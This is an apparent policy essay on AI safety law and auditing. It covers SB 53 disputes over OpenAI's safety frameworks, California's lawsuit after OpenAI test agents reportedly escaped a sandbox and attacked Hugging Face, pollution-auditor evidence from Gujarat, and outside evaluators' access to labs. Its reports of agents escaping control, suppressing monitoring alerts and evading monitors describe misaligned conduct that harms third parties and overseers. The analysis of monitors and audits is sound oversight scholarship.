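The first accusation came in February, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards required by the company's own framework. The group alleged that the framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop it from acting deceptively,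 sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment.

This dispute exposes a weakness in letting developers set their own standards. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but only if the attorney general brought a case, and that office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even then, the court would have to decide what OpenAI's own document meant, whereas under a duty of care it would decide whether releasing the model without the safeguards was reasonable.

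The September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework it uses to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and tied particular safeguards to each rating. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no such ratings.

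OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had assessed the models privately, SB 53 would have required it to publish a summary.

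Publishing the ratings would not have stopped the attack, but making them might have helped, because a high rating for loss of control in June would have committed OpenAI to further safeguards. It is unknown whether those safeguards would have made the sandbox more secure.

The Midas Project could make this accusation without access to OpenAI's computers because one public document made a specific promise that it could compare with the contents of others. SB 53 has a real benefit here, since without it a broken promise of this kind might have been only an embarrassment. But the law also gives OpenAI a reason to promise less in the next version of its framework. A developer may change its framework under SB 53 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

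The possible penalty is small. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

### California's lawsuit

In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop certain high-risk tests, saying it might have broken existing state and federal laws, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) said that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. This is a criticism of how careful OpenAI was, and it would apply regardless of what OpenAI had disclosed.

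California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30. He sued on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a provision on *public nuisances*, which are interferences with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

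The caption doesn't cite SB 53, but the state may still be relying on it, because plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law can also cover misleading statements about ordinary security.

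The state mainly alleges that OpenAI misled people and endangered the public. It says OpenAI claimed to monitor its models closely and test them in secure sandboxes, when it was not following its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks leading up to the attack, which was "entirely foreseeable".

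OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack, OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. Its steps included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

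The state's second allegation resembles a claim that OpenAI breached a duty of care, because it concerns conduct and would survive even if OpenAI had been completely honest. If it were a negligence claim, showing that other labs acted the same way would not be a complete defense, as in the case of the tugboat without a radio. But the caption refers to nuisance and unfair competition, and the plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face. Even if California wins, the case may therefore do little to clarify what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. It may also settle, as most lawsuits do.

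The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each person OpenAI misled. But the state's other demands could matter more. It wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to end the nuisance could require specific safeguards, which nobody can demand under SB 53 if OpenAI hasn't promised them.

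### What the investigation uncovered

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If so, an investigation into possible wrongdoing revealed a figure that SB 53's reporting rules had not, much as lawsuits by American states brought out the tobacco industry's internal documents.

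Investigators also lack some of the information they want. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will keep doing so.

The lawsuit also uses information that OpenAI chose to publish. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts from its monitoring systems, and its research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures complement the state's claims about OpenAI's conduct by supplying evidence for them. But, as the economic models suggest, other developers may now be less candid for fear that their reports will help someone sue them.

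### Promises and general duties

SB 53 did not require a report, and the state then sued under general laws that don't depend on SB 53's narrow definitions. Those laws and ordinary negligence law were also in force when OpenAI ran the test, and they did not prevent the attack either. The lawsuit shows that a state can use general laws to respond to a harm that legislators had not precisely anticipated, but it is not evidence that those laws deter such harms. No court has yet held that OpenAI broke any of them.

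One could also argue that disclosure succeeded, because published promises gave watchdogs and the state something to enforce. The Midas Project's accusations and the state's claim about misleading assurances both support this view. But SB 53 explains only part of this success. According to its findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the state says OpenAI has been assuring the public about its safeguards for years. Even without the law, OpenAI could have made many of the statements California is now suing it over.

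SB 53 does stop large developers from withdrawing their frameworks altogether, which matters because voluntary promises may not last. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points. SB 53 would not have prevented these changes, because it lets developers weaken a framework as long as they explain why.

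Suppose a competitor used the same flawed sandbox but had warned the public that its test environments might fail. If its agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm would be the same, but the state could bring only the claim about missing safeguards, because the company would have given no misleading assurances. When a company promises little, protection for third parties therefore depends on the part of California's case that resembles a duty of care.

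State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible because the bill combined its duty of care with annual outside audits. But the duty covered only "critical harm", so the state would have had to convince a court that OpenAI's tests created an unreasonable risk of far worse harm than Hugging Face suffered. A company that trusted its sandbox might also have run the same test under either law.

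OpenAI changed its conduct after the attack. It said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. These changes came before California sued, so publicity alone may have prompted them. But 15 attorneys general had already threatened legal action, and OpenAI had its own reasons to keep control of its models. Unlike the mine-safety study, this case has no comparison group to separate these influences, because Anthropic and Meta faced the same publicity and much the same laws.

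OpenAI is also an unusual defendant. When it restructured in 2025, Bonta obtained concessions meant to make it prioritize safety and use its charitable assets properly, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). California has no such history with most other developers, and it might know less about an escape at one of them, particularly if the victim never noticed the intrusion or couldn't trace it.

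## Evidence on audits and outside inspection

OpenAI chose which outsiders could examine the Hugging Face attack and what they could look at. The inspectors whose findings go into restaurant grades and mine-safety records don't need a company's permission to inspect it. An *audit* is an outsider's check on what a company reports or does. If auditors reliably catch companies that describe bad practices as good ones, a company has to improve to look good, and a disclosure rule works more like a duty. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor needs a standard to measure the company against.

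### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. In the ordinary system, each factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The rules look strict on paper, since auditors need technical degrees, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports.

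Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. When the researchers sent engineers to repeat the readings at plants under the ordinary system, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible.

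The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

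Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

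This is one of the few disclosure studies that trace a rule's effects from better information to less harm. But the audits went to a regulator, not the public, and both groups of plants had to obey the same pollution limits. Like the mine-safety study, the trial measures what better information adds to an existing duty. Without limits or penalties, honest audits would have given Gujarat's plants much less reason to cut pollution.

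### Why it matters who pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $200,000 over the next few years from a client that will leave if it gets a bad report. If nobody rechecks the auditor's work, an honest report costs it $200,000 and a false one costs nothing. Suppose instead that a regulator rechecks one audit in five and bars any auditor it catches lying, which would cost this auditor $2 million in future profits. A false report then costs $400,000 on average, so the auditor does better by being honest. If the regulator rechecks only one audit in twenty, the average cost falls to $100,000, and the auditor does better by lying.

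Assigning auditors and fixing their fees removes the reward for leniency. Duflo and colleagues introduced all their changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, but they argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked its readings. Rechecks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. And no auditor will do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

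New York City's audits of hiring software resemble Gujarat's old system in that employers choose their auditors. The city's own checks missed most of the possible violations that New York State's auditors later found. By contrast, several of the outside assessors who examine frontier AI models refuse payment from the developers, though the assessors still depend on the developers for access.

### What METR saw that the public did not

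Anthropic publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as low. It had rated this risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Three researchers at METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed the August rating using Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If they are right, the risk could rise as models improve, even if Anthropic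 keeps all its current safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

Some examples appeared only in the internal report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

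There are good reasons to keep some of this material private. An example of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. A stricter disclosure law could require companies to disclose some of what they withhold, but it would be unwise to require them to disclose all of it.

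The same August report also said publicly that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rule against false statements would hardly apply to wording like this, but an outsider with the private report noticed the discrepancy at once.

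METR's own publications leave gaps too. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, since they can't see most of that evidence.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

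How far readers can trust an assessor depends on what it is allowed to see and publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review, though it made no redactions. It has since given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and can no longer veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements.

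| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Much like an employee's | A few models, selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for sensitive information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
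| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| May say that redactions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they can see anything more, and can ask assessors to delay publication.

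The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose long before the finished model existed, so tests of finished models could not have caught it. Transluce will examine at least one internal model, but it can publish only what it learns about released ones. It will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers about them.

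The right to describe redactions is useful even if the redacted information stays private. If Apollo Research wants to publish something it learned from an engineer and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers then know that the information exists and can draw an inference from OpenAI's silence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He is less sure that Goodfire is acting as an independent assessor. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

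In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the legal independence test for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

METR's experience with Anthropic supports that last point. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also warned that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment from Anthropic, so it didn't face the fee pressure that Gujarat's auditors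 did, but the fear of losing access can have a similar effect. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

So far, the assessors have not behaved like Gujarat's lenient auditors. METR criticized Anthropic's report while Anthropic could still veto the review. The assessors' work may also have led to fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

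### Audits that laws and agreements require

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. A compulsory audit can still be weak, and the Gujarat trial suggests that the quality of these audits will depend in large part on whether developers can choose a lenient auditor and whether anyone repeats part of the auditor's work.

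The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The accord itself gives nobody a legal claim if a company breaks its promise.

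A third design offers companies legal protection in return for accepting outside rules. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The government could withdraw the license of a body that did its job badly. The 2025 draft of California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a similar system, in which the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage.

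This approach is attractive because somebody other than the developer writes the rules and can revise them faster than a legislature can. But if developers can choose among several bodies, a body has a reason to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. A lax certificate would also be worse than a lax audit, because it could take away a victim's right to sue. The government would need to repeat some of each body's tests as well as read its reports. A more cautious version would treat certification as evidence of care that a victim could rebut, as Colorado's 2024 law did with developers' disclosures.

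### Honesty and adequacy

An honest auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can still give a dangerous company a clean report if the audit only checks whether the company keeps its promises, not whether those promises are good enough. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to review its agents' activity logs once a week, and the auditor finds that staff have done so every week. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so agents could carry out a similar attack entirely between two reviews.

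SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, so an audit that only checks compliance with a framework has the same weaknesses as the framework. Such an audit could also give developers another reason to promise little, since the auditor's approval looks the same however much they promise.

Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because companies don't always follow their own rules or know when they have broken them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but left them off for eleven months, across 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, so the problem was not dishonesty. An auditor who compared the list of safeguards with every way people were using the models might have found the lapse much sooner.

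METR has also judged whether Anthropic's case for low risk is good enough, which an ordinary compliance audit would never do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. When METR reviewed the same subject in the August report, it agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are expert opinions, however, and Anthropic doesn't have to act on them.

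### What standard an auditor would need

Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it, so an engineer could repeat the reading and expect a similar number. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of AI auditing has gone further than the science supports. Developers don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it.

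This objection is much weaker for hiring software, because auditors already compare how often a tool selects women and men. Legislators could require employers to fix or justify any tool that fails the four-fifths rule. The audit would then come close to testing whether the tool is adequate, if auditors had complete data on who applied.

For frontier models, a standard could start with safeguards that outsiders can measure. An auditor might plant 100 harmless sabotage attempts in a developer's systems and require the developer's monitors to catch at least 95. A second auditor could repeat the test, as the engineers repeated readings in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

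Even if the monitors caught all 100 planted attempts in such a test, they might still miss up to about 3% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a developer's agents made 1,000 attempts, about 30 could go undetected. Real attempts might also be harder to detect than the planted ones. The required catch rate should therefore depend on how much damage a missed attempt could do, as the required level of care does in Judge Hand's formula. A developer shouldn't set that rate alone, because strangers would bear much of the damage.

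Setting safety standards well will take public evidence. Cotra worries that these standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't examine. If Anthropic redacts the most informative parts of METR's work, other researchers can't use them to learn which tests predict trouble. Confidential inspection can protect people from one company's mistakes, but public disclosure lets later auditors design better tests.

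Until such standards exist, an auditor's criticism could still matter in court. Suppose an assessor tells a developer in writing that its monitoring is weak, and one of the developer's AI agents later evades that monitoring and damages a stranger's computers. The developer would then find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But the stranger could use that evidence only if the developer owed her a duty of care. The developer would also have another reason to limit what the next assessor sees, since any written criticism could be used against it.
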